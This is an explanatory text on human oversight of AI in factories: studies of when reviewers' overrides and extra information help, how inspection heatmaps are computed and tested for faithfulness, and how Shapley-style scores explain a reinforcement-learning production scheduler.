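Hemmer and colleagues tested information asymmetry by asking people recruited online to estimate the prices of 15 houses. Their AI model used each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers showed photographs of the houses to some participants but not to the model. For each house, participants gave their own estimate, saw the AI's estimate with a range of uncertainty, and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers 101 people, 48 of whom had the photographs.

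| Average error | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People after seeing the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only people with photographs improved on the AI by a statistically significant amount, even though their own estimates were much worse than the AI's. A reviewer can therefore be less accurate than the model and still improve its output if they have relevant information that the model lacks.

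Participants achieved less than half of the improvement available to them. The group with photographs would have beaten the AI by $61,970 on average if they had picked the better of the two estimates for every house. They realised 45% of that, or $27,860, but lost a net $12,789 through their other adjustments, so they beat the AI by about $15,000. The group without photographs had less to gain and realised 34% of it.

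Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues published a short version of the experiment before the journal article, as *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022). It adds that the researchers stressed to participants that the AI did not have the photographs. A factory reviewer often has no such assurance. An inspector who notices a dent, for example, may not know whether the model had a picture of that side.

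In a second experiment in the 2025 article, people and models had the same inputs. The 144 participants classified 15 distorted pictures of things such as dogs and aeroplanes, with help from one of two AI models. Both models got 26.7% of the pictures wrong, and people alone got about 30% wrong. The researchers had trained one of the models to do well on pictures that people find hard. Participants who worked with that model got 14.6% wrong, and those who worked with the ordinary one got 24.7% wrong.

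This is good evidence for same-input access, since people who saw exactly what the model saw still corrected many of its errors. But the size of the gain depended on whether the model and people failed on different pictures, and the researchers had trained one model to fail on different pictures from people. A factory that buys a model for its overall accuracy doesn't know how much the model's errors overlap with its inspectors' errors. It can find out by having both judge the same few hundred parts and comparing which ones they get wrong.

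### Adjusting for something the model already counted

Private information, which the person has and the model lacks, is useful only if the person applies it in the right cases. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, expected people to follow a simpler habit called naïve advice weighting. They would take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights in every case, whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't.

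A planner who averages their own prediction with the algorithm's will follow the algorithm too closely when they have information it lacks, and not closely enough when they don't. In a made-up example, the algorithm predicts that customers will order 100 units of each of two products. The planner has just heard that a customer is cancelling an order for 40 units of the first product, so they correctly predict 60. Averaging gives 80, which is too high. For the second product, the planner has no special information but has a feeling that demand will be 130. Averaging gives 115, when the planner should have kept the algorithm's 100.

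In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. As expected, they tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which data the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced prediction error by 25%. In a third, steering participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm reduced error by 34%.

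The second experiment supports a reason for input access that the opening argument leaves out. A planner who hears about a cancellation has to know whether the program's prediction already accounts for it. If the prediction of 100 does, subtracting 40 counts the cancellation twice. The planner may only need to see whether the cancelled order was in the program's data, without understanding how the program works.

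Reviewers may correct for something the AI has already considered. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an article from Kühne Logistics University in Germany, describes a 2022 study of 30 million forecasts for a large European retailer. Grocery planners changed about 5% of the AI's forecasts, and only half of the changes improved the forecast. According to Khosrowabadi, one of the researchers, planners tended to overcompensate for factors such as weather and discounts that the AI had already considered. A production planner could make the same mistake by adding an hour for cleaning to a schedule that already includes it.

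### Overrides in shops and bakeries

Most field studies of overrides come from retail. In *Marrying math and mind*, Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the production planning literature and found that it mainly deals with algorithm design. To learn how a planner can best work with an algorithm, they had to draw on research into forecasting and information systems.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) tested what happened when a car parts seller let its merchants overrule a data-driven tool. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profitability. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that a tool has little past data about a new product.

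*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* (FM magazine, January 2024) describes a study by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole of a similar business, where a model recommended which parts each store should stock. Managers overrode about 48% of its recommendations in one product category. Overriding was probably a mistake in 38% of all decisions, or roughly four in five overrides, and justified in about 10%. In another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation that they could have improved.

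The managers' overrides helped when a part was new or its demand was volatile, but did harm when they came from pressure by independent store owners. These owners were wary of tying up cash and saw the model as a way to sell them more stock. Managers lowered the recommendation in 37% of their overrides for these owners, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. The model didn't have information about the owners' wishes, but those wishes didn't help predict whether a part would sell.

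People may also override a model because of its past mistakes. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. After poor forecasts, managers made larger adjustments when the forecasts came from an AI system rather than a traditional one. An inspector who remembers that the model missed a crack last week may likewise reject good boards this week.

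Some of these overrides may look worse than they were, because the researchers scored them against a goal that the person didn't share. Fahse and Schmitt (*Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, 2023) studied more than 1.4 million sales forecasts at a bakery business over 69 months and found that human intervention made the forecasts worse overall. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (*When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, 2025) combined almost a million forecasting decisions with interviews at a bakery chain. They found that workers overruled the AI deliberately, using what they could see and sense on the spot and also acting on motives that mattered to their craft but had little to do with economic efficiency. A planner who moves an order for a reason missing from the solver's objective weights will also look wrong by those weights.

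These findings apply more to planners than to inspectors. A sales forecast is a prediction, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people are less reliable at predicting than at noticing that an image classifier has called a dog a cat. An inspector usually judges something that is already there. A planner does some of both, and may know that a machine is broken while also predicting an urgent order next week. I expect overrides based on the broken machine to do much better than those based on the predicted order.

 

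### When extra access should help

Extra data should improve a reviewer's decisions when the data are relevant to the case, the model didn't have them, and the reviewer knows it didn't. News of a breakdown that happened after the solver copied the factory's data meets all three conditions. News that a supplier had quality problems last month doesn't, because it doesn't help the inspector tell one board from another and may only lead them to reject more boards overall. A customer's angry phone call is relevant to the schedule unless the objective weights already give that customer priority.

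The reviewer also needs time to use the data. Allegheny County introduced its score because each case came with hundreds of data elements, more than workers could use systematically. The circuit-board workers in the Siemens experiment had about ten seconds per board. If a station took 20 pictures of each board, looking at each picture for half a second would take all ten seconds. A factory could show the extra pictures only on request, or only for the sides where the model's camera has a poor view.

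Dividing the work is sometimes better than having one person weigh all the evidence. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI could be corrected, it was best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. In the underside example, the model could judge the top of each part while an inspector judges the underside without seeing the model's score, and the factory would reject a part if either found a defect. Software can also weigh the two judgments. Liu and Steyvers, in *Combining Human and AI Strengths in Object Counting under Information Asymmetry*, propose a method that combines human and AI predictions according to the quality of the information each received.

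A factory can test whether extra access is worth the time. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives a method for calculating how much value each piece of information adds beyond what the person's or the model's decisions already use. A simpler test is to have inspectors judge comparable batches with and without the extra view, then compare the detection rates and the number of good parts rejected. If 5 in every 1,000 parts have underside defects, the factory would need 10,000 parts to include 50 defective ones, so adding known defective parts to the batches would be quicker. The result would then show whether inspectors can find such defects, though they may look harder because they see them more often than usual.

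## What a heatmap on an inspection image does and does not show

Heatmaps on inspection images look similar, usually with red for the highest values, but engineers can calculate those values in very different ways. A red patch on a casting may mean that the region raised the model's score for "crack", or only that it looks unlike anything on a good casting. A reviewer can't interpret the patch without knowing which calculation produced it.

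Grad-CAM, attention rollout and RISE are three common methods for explaining a classifier, a model that sorts images into named classes such as "scratch" and "no defect". An anomaly map comes from a model trained only on images of good parts.

### How software makes four kinds of map

Grad-CAM suits networks that keep a grid of positions until late in the calculation. Most of these are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter in the last layer fills a grid, called a feature map, with high values where it finds its pattern, such as a dark line or a round edge. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and adds the weighted maps together. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, give formulas for the two steps, which in simplified notation are:

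α_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all positions (i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k × A_k(i, j)), summed over all feature maps k

Here y is the network's score for the class, A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions. The derivative ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) is the rate at which the score changes as that one value increases. The second formula replaces negative sums with zero, so only regions that favour the class remain.

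Suppose two feature maps have four positions each. The first has a 4 in the top left corner, zeros elsewhere and a weight of 0.5. The second has a 3 in the bottom right corner, zeros elsewhere and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −0.6 in the bottom right, so only the top left stays on the map. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Because of the rescaling, a map usually has a bright red spot whether its highest value was 2 or 0.002.

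Attention rollout is for vision transformers. These networks cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. An additional token gathers information for the final decision. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. Rollout combines the weights of all layers:

Â = ½ × A + ½ × I for each layer, and R = Â_last × … × Â_2 × Â_1

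A is the layer's table of attention weights. I, the identity matrix, stands for the content each token carries over unchanged. The heatmap is the decision token's row of R.

For example, take an image with only two patches, P and Q, and a network with two layers. In the first layer, P's attention weights are 40% for Q and 60% for itself, while Q and the decision token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the decision token's weights are 60% for P, 10% for Q and 30% for itself. After halving, Q contributes 0.05 directly and 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 through P, for a total of 0.11. P contributes 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, so the map colours P about twice as strongly as Q.

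RISE, short for "randomized input sampling for explanation", ignores the inside of the model. It hides random parts of the image, runs the model on what is left and records the model's confidence in the class. Jia and colleagues repeated this with 4,000 random masks, each of which started as a grid of 8 by 8 cells with a 50% chance of leaving each cell visible. The value of a pixel is the average, over all masks, of the confidence multiplied by 1 if the pixel was visible and 0 if it was hidden. (The real masks have soft edges, so values in between also occur.)

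Suppose the model's confidence averages 0.8 when a scratch is visible and 0.3 when it is hidden. A pixel on the scratch gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A pixel far away is visible half the time whether or not the scratch is, so its average confidence is 0.55 and it gets 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. The scratch therefore stands out on the heatmap. The method is slow, however. If one run takes 5 milliseconds, 4,000 runs in sequence take 20 seconds, twice as long as the workers in the Siemens experiment had for a whole board.

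An anomaly map needs no defect classes at all. PatchCore, for example, uses an existing network to turn each region of an image into a list of numbers describing its texture and shape. It stores the lists from the good images. For each region of a new image, it then measures the distance to the most similar stored list:

anomaly value of a region = smallest distance to any stored good region

| Map | Question it answers | What the engineer needs |
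|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Where did the network find patterns that raise its score for this class? | The network's internal values and derivatives |
| Attention rollout | From which patches did information reach the decision token? | The attention weights of every layer |
| RISE | Which regions go with higher confidence when they stay visible? | A way to run the model on altered images |
| Anomaly map | Which regions look least like anything on a good part? | An anomaly model, which produces the map itself |

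A factory may be able to use RISE even if the vendor keeps its classifier secret, provided the vendor's software accepts altered images and returns a confidence score. Rollout doesn't separate evidence for "scratch" from evidence for "no defect".

PatchCore bases its score for the whole image on the region farthest from its stored examples. The map is therefore part of the calculation behind the verdict, and the reddest region almost certainly produced the high score. But the map shows only where a part looks unusual. A crack, a fingerprint and an approved component from a new supplier can all be equally far from the stored examples, so an inspector can't tell from the distance which one is present or why. The map can also stay dark over a real defect. If a correct component is in the wrong place, PatchCore may find a close match among regions stored from elsewhere on good boards.

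### Faithful maps and plausible maps

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what actually drove the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. An inspector who knows where the defect is can judge plausibility by eye, and researchers measure it by comparing the heatmap with an outline that a person has drawn around the defect. Nobody can judge faithfulness by eye, because knowing where the defect is doesn't reveal what the model used.

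Measures of faithfulness and plausibility can favour different methods. In an experiment from before 2025, Clement, Nguyen and colleagues, in *XAI-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Models for Visual Quality Inspection*, compared Grad-CAM with four related methods on photographs of power lines and pylons. HiResCAM came first on both measures of faithfulness but last on one of the three measures of plausibility, while GradCAM++ came first on two of the three. HiResCAM scored only slightly better than GradCAM++ on faithfulness, so the result is better evidence that the rankings can differ than that HiResCAM is the method to choose.

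### The deletion test

The deletion test is a common way to measure faithfulness. Software removes the pixels of an image in the order of importance given by the map, starting with the reddest, and runs the model again after each step. If the map found the pixels the model relied on, the model's confidence falls quickly. The deletion score is the average confidence over the whole process:

deletion score = ∫ P(class | image without the top fraction f of its pixels) df, for f from 0 to 1

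A lower score is better. In this made-up example, the model starts with a confidence of 0.90 in both cases:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A matching insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the reddest pixels first, so a higher score is better.

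Jia and colleagues ran both tests on the class the model had predicted, whether or not that prediction was correct. A map can therefore get an excellent score even when the model's decision is wrong. For example, if the model mistakes a speck of dust for a pit, a faithful map marks the dust.

### Four models and their maps on silicon wafers

According to Jia and colleagues, industrial papers overwhelmingly show heatmaps as illustrations without testing whether the marked pixels drive the prediction. Their own test, from May 2026, used wafer maps. A wafer is a silicon disc that holds many chips, and a wafer map is a grid that records which chips passed and which failed. The model has to name the pattern of failures, such as a ring at the edge or a cluster in the centre. The dataset has 172,950 labelled maps in nine classes, including "none".

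They trained four models three times each and tested the heatmaps on 594 images per model. They used attention rollout to make the heatmaps for ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer. For the other three models, they used Grad-CAM. Two of these, ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121, are convolutional networks, and the third, Swin-Tiny, is a transformer that keeps a grid of positions. In the table below, the last three columns come from a single training run per model, and balanced accuracy is the average over all nine classes.

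| Model and map | Balanced accuracy | Deletion score | Pixels removed in random order | RISE map instead | Pixels blurred instead of set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

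For the two most accurate models, removing pixels in the order Grad-CAM ranked them worked about as well as removing them at random. RISE scored around 0.1 for all four models, so each model relied on pixels that a heatmap could identify, and Grad-CAM mostly missed them.

A less accurate model might rely on fewer pixels and so be easier to explain, which would favour ViT-Tiny. Jia and colleagues checked this with 140 images that all four models classified correctly, and the ranking stayed the same. When they applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, its deletion score rose to 0.492, close to the score for deletion in random order. The large difference between ViT-Tiny and the other models therefore came mainly from the method used to make the heatmaps.

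The small images probably made Grad-CAM look worse than it would on a photograph. Each wafer map was 64 by 64 pixels, and Swin-Tiny's final grid had only 2 by 2 positions, so four values covered all 4,096 pixels. In their standard form, the two convolutional networks also shrink each side of an image by a factor of 32. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would give a grid of 32 by 32.

The ResNet18+CBAM maps had a worse problem than coarseness, because they showed nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes of wafer. This was hard to notice on the usual overlay, where the wafer showed through the colours and made the maps look different. The correlation between the map and the positions of the failed chips was 0.04, compared with 0.32 for attention rollout. DenseNet121's maps also changed little with the input, but their blob was in a different part of the image.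 A factory can easily check for this fault by displaying the maps of ten different parts side by side without the images underneath.

### Why the way of removing pixels matters

Removing a pixel means replacing its value, because the model needs a value in every position. Jia and colleagues first set the pixels to zero, which marks a position with no chip on a wafer map. When they instead used a blurred version of the surrounding area, the two models with the best scores became the two with the worst. ViT-Tiny went from 0.221 in that training run to 0.693, where lower is better, and ResNet18+CBAM moved into first place with 0.559.

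Neither way of removing pixels is clearly right. Blurring a compact cluster of failed chips may leave enough of it for the model to recognise, so a heatmap that marked the cluster exactly would score poorly. Setting the pixels to zero erases the cluster but leaves holes that no real wafer has, and the model's confidence may fall because of those holes rather than the loss of the cluster.

The same map can therefore rank as the most faithful of four or one of the least, depending on a setting the reviewer never sees. A claim that a heatmap is faithful is incomplete unless it names the model, the map method and the way of removing pixels. Jia and colleagues recommend reporting all three, along with comparisons such as a random order. A map that beats a random order under several replacements is more convincing than one with a very low score under a single replacement.

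They also tested the models on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, this time with two classes, "good" and "defective". The ranking changed again. The Grad-CAM maps scored between 0.413 and 0.671, and attention rollout came last with 0.770. RISE, the best method on wafers, did worse than Grad-CAM on all three models that used it. These results come from one training run per model and 200 images of defective parts.

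Blank areas may have distorted this test. With the RISE map, DenseNet121's confidence that the part was defective averaged 94% over the whole deletion process. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, it must have averaged at least 87% in the second half, when most of the picture was blank. The model may have treated the blank areas as damage, in which case removing the true defect could hardly lower its confidence. For photographs of metal or plastic, filling the gap with the same region from a good part would probably make the test fairer, although the edges of the pasted region could also look like a defect.

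The photographs also gave a clear example of a heatmap that was plausible but not faithful. Attention rollout had the worst deletion score, so it was the least faithful of the four maps by this test, but it overlapped best with the defects that people had outlined. An inspector comparing the maps by eye would therefore probably have preferred it.

### Earlier objections and the replies to them

Researchers had raised doubts about heatmaps years before the wafer test, mostly using everyday or medical images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heatmap changes when the model does. They replaced a trained network's learned values with random ones, layer by layer, and made the map again. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

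A map that explains the model should change substantially in both tests. Maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients did. Guided backpropagation traces the score back to single pixels, dropping negative contributions along the way. Its maps did not change when the network's values were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. On an inspection image, such a map would outline a scratch even if the model had learned nothing about scratches.

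*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Researchers still use the test. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps of a new type of transformer changed strongly after randomisation. The paper takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model uses.

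However, a heatmap can pass the randomisation test without depending on the image. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, yet on the wafers it produced a blob that hardly moved from one image to the next. If such a blob depends on the network's learned values, randomising them would move it, and the map would pass.

People also hoped heatmaps would expose models that rely on the wrong feature. Suppose workers mark defective housings with a dot of red paint before someone photographs them for training. The model may learn to look for the dot. Parts in production haven't been painted yet, so a heatmap can't highlight the dot.

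In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained models to rely on misleading cues. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then compared these models' heatmaps with those of normal models. When the researchers knew what to look for and the image contained it, the maps could reveal a visible cue such as the tag, but they did less well with the blur. When the researchers didn't know the cue, none of the methods could reliably distinguish the two kinds of model. Some maps also marked the tag when the model didn't use it.

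In the same project, 200 people rated whether a model that classified dog breeds was ready for use. Without a warning about possible false cues, no type of explanation helped them detect the faulty models. The four heatmap methods tested did not include Grad-CAM, rollout or RISE. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to score explanations and argued that some may detect unknown cues after all. A factory that suspects a particular cue can test it directly by painting a dot on ten good housings and seeing whether the model rejects them.

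Different methods also give different maps for the same image and model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggested training models so that the explanation methods agree more. That would make the maps less confusing for reviewers, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025) reviewed 75 studies from industry and medicine and found no method that was best everywhere. Methods based on derivatives, such as Grad-CAM, were fast but coarse, while those that alter the input gave finer detail but needed more computation.

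### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the values it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, the value the method gives each input depends only on that input's effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two popular methods, have both properties.

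Suppose two models each take a single input, the brightness of a spot, and both give this spot a score of 0.9 and have an average score of 0.4. Completeness requires the method to give brightness a value of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for both models. But if the spot were slightly brighter, the first model's score might rise while the second's might fall, and someone who sees only the 0.5 can't tell which model they have.

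The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, as long as they are flexible enough, which ordinary neural networks are. Suppose someone uses the values to decide whether a small change in one input would affect the output. For any rule they might follow,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a real effect, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting that there is none. If the rule always has at least a 70% chance of detecting a real effect, then for some model it also reports a nonexistent effect at least 70% of the time. Guessing "yes" 70% of the time without looking at the explanation does equally well.

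This theorem describes the worst case and doesn't cover Grad-CAM, attention rollout, RISE or anomaly maps. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary trained networks. On pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, every method they tried was close to random guessing, including simple ones outside the theorem. On tables of data, some of the simple methods did much better. However, the image experiments tested one pixel at a time, whereas an inspector wants to know about a scratch that covers hundreds of pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) found an even stricter limit for very simple models with correlated inputs, but a positive result for methods that score groups of inputs together.

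Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead choosing one exact question and running the model many times to answer it. In their example, finding out whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. An engineer can do that once before installing a model, but an inspector can't do it for every part.

### Recognising an image from the marked area alone

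Researchers can also test a map by hiding everything it doesn't mark and asking people what the picture shows. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, reports such a test with photographs of objects, rooms and landscapes. Some cut-outs showed the areas marked by Grad-CAM or by XRAI, a method that scores connected regions. Others showed areas that people had looked at or selected by hand. Both the participants and the network that the maps were meant to explain classified the cut-outs.

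People could easily use the Grad-CAM cut-outs of rooms and landscapes but had trouble with those of objects. The reverse was true for XRAI. The network's results largely followed the same pattern for both methods, but they differed from people's results on the cut-outs made by people.

A small defect is more like an object than a landscape, because the evidence is all in one place. If the result carries over to factory images, Grad-CAM would be a poor choice for scratches and pits, but nobody seems to have tested this. A good result in such a test would also be limited evidence that the heatmap shows what the model used, because any inspector can name a scratch from a cut-out of it, whether or not the model relied on it.

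### A correct rejection with the wrong area marked

One wafer in the test by Jia and colleagues had a cluster of failed chips in its centre. DenseNet121 classified it correctly, but the reddest area of the Grad-CAM map was in the lower left, far from the cluster. Jia and colleagues also mapped the same decision by covering one region at a time and measuring the change in the model's confidence. That map highlighted the centre, so the model had probably used the cluster and the Grad-CAM map was wrong.

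An inspector would normally have only one of these maps. Suppose a model rejects a bracket with a crack in its flange, and the heatmap marks undamaged metal around a bolt hole. Müller and colleagues list three possible reasons for a mismatch between a map and human judgment. The model may have used an unsuitable area, the map may not show what the model used, or the person may be mistaken about which area matters. The third is unlikely here because the crack is easy to see.

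The inspector should reject the bracket whether or not the map is right, but the map's accuracy matters for later brackets. If the map is wrong, the model can recognise cracks and the factory needs a better map. If the map is right, the model may have learned that brackets from one supplier, whose bolt holes look slightly different, are often cracked. It would then miss cracks in brackets from other suppliers.

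An engineer can investigate by covering the crack with the matching region from a good bracket and running the model again, then repeating the test for the marked area.

| Confidence in "defective" with the crack covered | Confidence with the marked area covered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Hardly changes | The model used the crack, and the map is wrong |
| Hardly changes | Falls | The model used the bolt hole, and the map is right |
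| Falls | Falls | The model used both areas |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The model used something else, or either area was enough by itself, or the pasted region looks like a defect |

An inspector who has ten seconds per part and can't rerun the model can't do this test. When they see a crack, a correct verdict and a red patch on sound metal, they can't tell whether the model or the map failed.

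## What can be explained about a production schedule

A scheduling model works from numbers such as demand and stock rather than images, so engineers usually explain its decisions by scoring how much each number contributed. Like heatmaps, these scores come from a separate calculation that can get them wrong. Even correct scores are not enough for a planner, who has to approve a whole series of decisions and often wants to know how a different series would have turned out.

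### A scheduler trained by reward

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) tried to explain a model that schedules production for a large German manufacturer of household appliances. The model decides the order in which a single pre-assembly station makes eight types of semi-finished product, one type at a time. These go into a buffer store with limited space, and four final assembly stations take them out in an order fixed in advance. If the next product on a final assembly station's list isn't in the buffer, that station stands idle. Switching pre-assembly from one type to another can also require setup work.

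The model learned by reinforcement learning, which trains an "agent" by trial and error, here in a simulated factory. At each step, the agent receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the factory, and picks an action. The simulation moves forward and returns a reward. Training adjusts the agent's neural network so that its actions earn a high total of future rewards:

total = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

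Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of the next steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The state has 33 numbers. For each of the eight products, it includes the demand over the next 24 hours that the buffer can't cover, the same figure for the rest of the planning period, and how long the stock will last. One number shows how full the buffer is, and eight yes-or-no values show which product the station made last. Each of the eight possible actions makes a lot of 50 units of a different product.

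The reward is a set of penalties. The main one is for the risk of a shortage, which Fischer and colleagues call criticality:

criticality = uncovered demand over the next 24 hours ÷ time the stock will last

The agent also loses reward for every setup and whenever the stock of any product would last less than 30 minutes. In one recorded decision, product 5 had no uncovered demand, so its criticality was 0. Product 8 had a demand of 0.191 and stock of 0.174 on the network's scales, which gives a criticality of 1.098. The agent switched from product 5 to product 8, whose criticality fell to 0.875 after one lot and to 0.716 after another.

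The manufacturer's main aim is to avoid idle time in final assembly, but the reward penalises criticality because the agent learned much better that way. An explanation can therefore show that the agent's decisions made sense given its reward without showing that the schedule avoided idle time.

### Two ways to score the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the network's output for this decision and its average output. The method reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change in output when it appears. Because the credit depends on the order, the method averages it over all possible orders:

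φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out input i

M is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known.

Suppose a network has two inputs, stock and demand, and its average output for "make product 8" is 0.10. The expected output is 0.30 if only the low stock is known, 0.20 if only the high demand is known, and 0.70 if both are. When stock comes first, it adds 0.20 and demand then adds 0.40. When demand comes first, it adds 0.10 and stock then adds 0.50. The Shapley value of each input is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 0.35 for stock and 0.25 for demand. These values add up to the rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

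With 33 inputs there are about 8.6 billion sets to consider for every decision. Fischer and colleagues used DeepSHAP, which approximates the values by comparing the state with a background sample of other states and tracing the difference back through the network. For a simple part of the network, the approximation is:

φ_i ≈ m_i × (x_i − average of x_i)

x_i is the input's value and m_i measures how strongly it affects the output.

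Their other method, input times gradient, needs no background sample:

R_i = x_i × ∂S/∂x_i

S is the network's score for an action, and ∂S/∂x_i is the derivative, or rate of change, of that score with respect to input x_i. If the stock of product 8 is 0.2 and the derivative is −0.5, the stock's contribution is 0.2 × −0.5 = −0.10, so it counted against making more of product 8.

This method always gives an input of zero a score of zero, however much the input matters. If a product has run out, its stock level scores zero even when the empty stock is why the system decided to make more. DeepSHAP compares the stock level with the average, so it can give empty stock a nonzero score.

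### What the scores showed about the agent

Before applying either method, Fischer and colleagues wrote down what they expected. Under their shortage hypothesis, low stock of a product or high demand for it should count in favour of making it, and a shortage of another product should count against it. Under their setup hypothesis, having just made a product should count in favour of making it again.

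They then studied 103 recorded decisions, based on synthetic data designed to resemble the factory's. The agent made product 5 more than five times as often as product 8, the next most common, and never made products 2, 3, 4 or 6. These were the highest input-times-gradient scores for the decision to make product 5:

| Input | Score | Sign the hypotheses predict |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of product 5 | −0.17 | Negative |
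| Stock of product 8 | 0.12 | Positive |
| Last product was product 5 | 0.10 | Positive |
| Demand for product 5, rest of period | 0.08 | Positive |
| Stock of product 1 | 0.07 | Positive |
| Stock of product 6 | −0.06 | Positive |
| Demand for product 8, next 24 hours | −0.05 | Negative |

Six of the seven signs are as predicted. The exception is product 6, which is odd because the buffer already covered that week's demand for it, so its stock should hardly have mattered. The paper's text nevertheless lists product 6 among the products whose high stock favoured product 5.

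DeepSHAP gave a similar picture for product 5. The input that mattered most was whether the last product had been product 5, and full stocks of products 1, 7 and 8 also favoured it. The methods differed more on the products that the agent rarely made:

| Product | DeepSHAP | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports both hypotheses | Supports both |
| 5 | Supports both | Supports both |
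| 7 | Supports both, but only in one direction | Supports shortage, not setups |
| 8 | Supports shortage, and setups mostly in one direction | Weakly supports shortage, not setups |

"In one direction" means, for example, that not having just made product 7 counted against making it, but there was little sign that having just made it counted in favour. Input times gradient can't detect the first effect because the input for "not the last product" is zero. This may be part of why the method missed the setup hypothesis for products 7 and 8.

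In a second week, when the agent made only products 4 and 5, DeepSHAP again matched the hypotheses, while input times gradient gave partly contradictory results. Fischer and colleagues concluded that DeepSHAP suited their data better.

A match is weak evidence here because the hypotheses are loose. Having just made a product should favour making it again, but should count against it if another product is running short, so either a positive or a negative effect can fit. High demand for product 1 later in the period favoured making product 8, which looks wrong. Fischer and colleagues suggested that product 8 was more urgent at the time, which may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. They acknowledge that their method has no precise rule for when a deviation is large enough to reject a hypothesis.

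An explanation that matches expert expectations is plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the agent decides. The project did not measure faithfulness or test the explanations with planners. Fischer and colleagues suggest giving planners the confirmed hypotheses in plain language instead of dozens of plots. A planner would then read, for example, that the agent tends to make products that are running short. This is useful background, but the planner still wouldn't know whether that was the reason for a particular decision.

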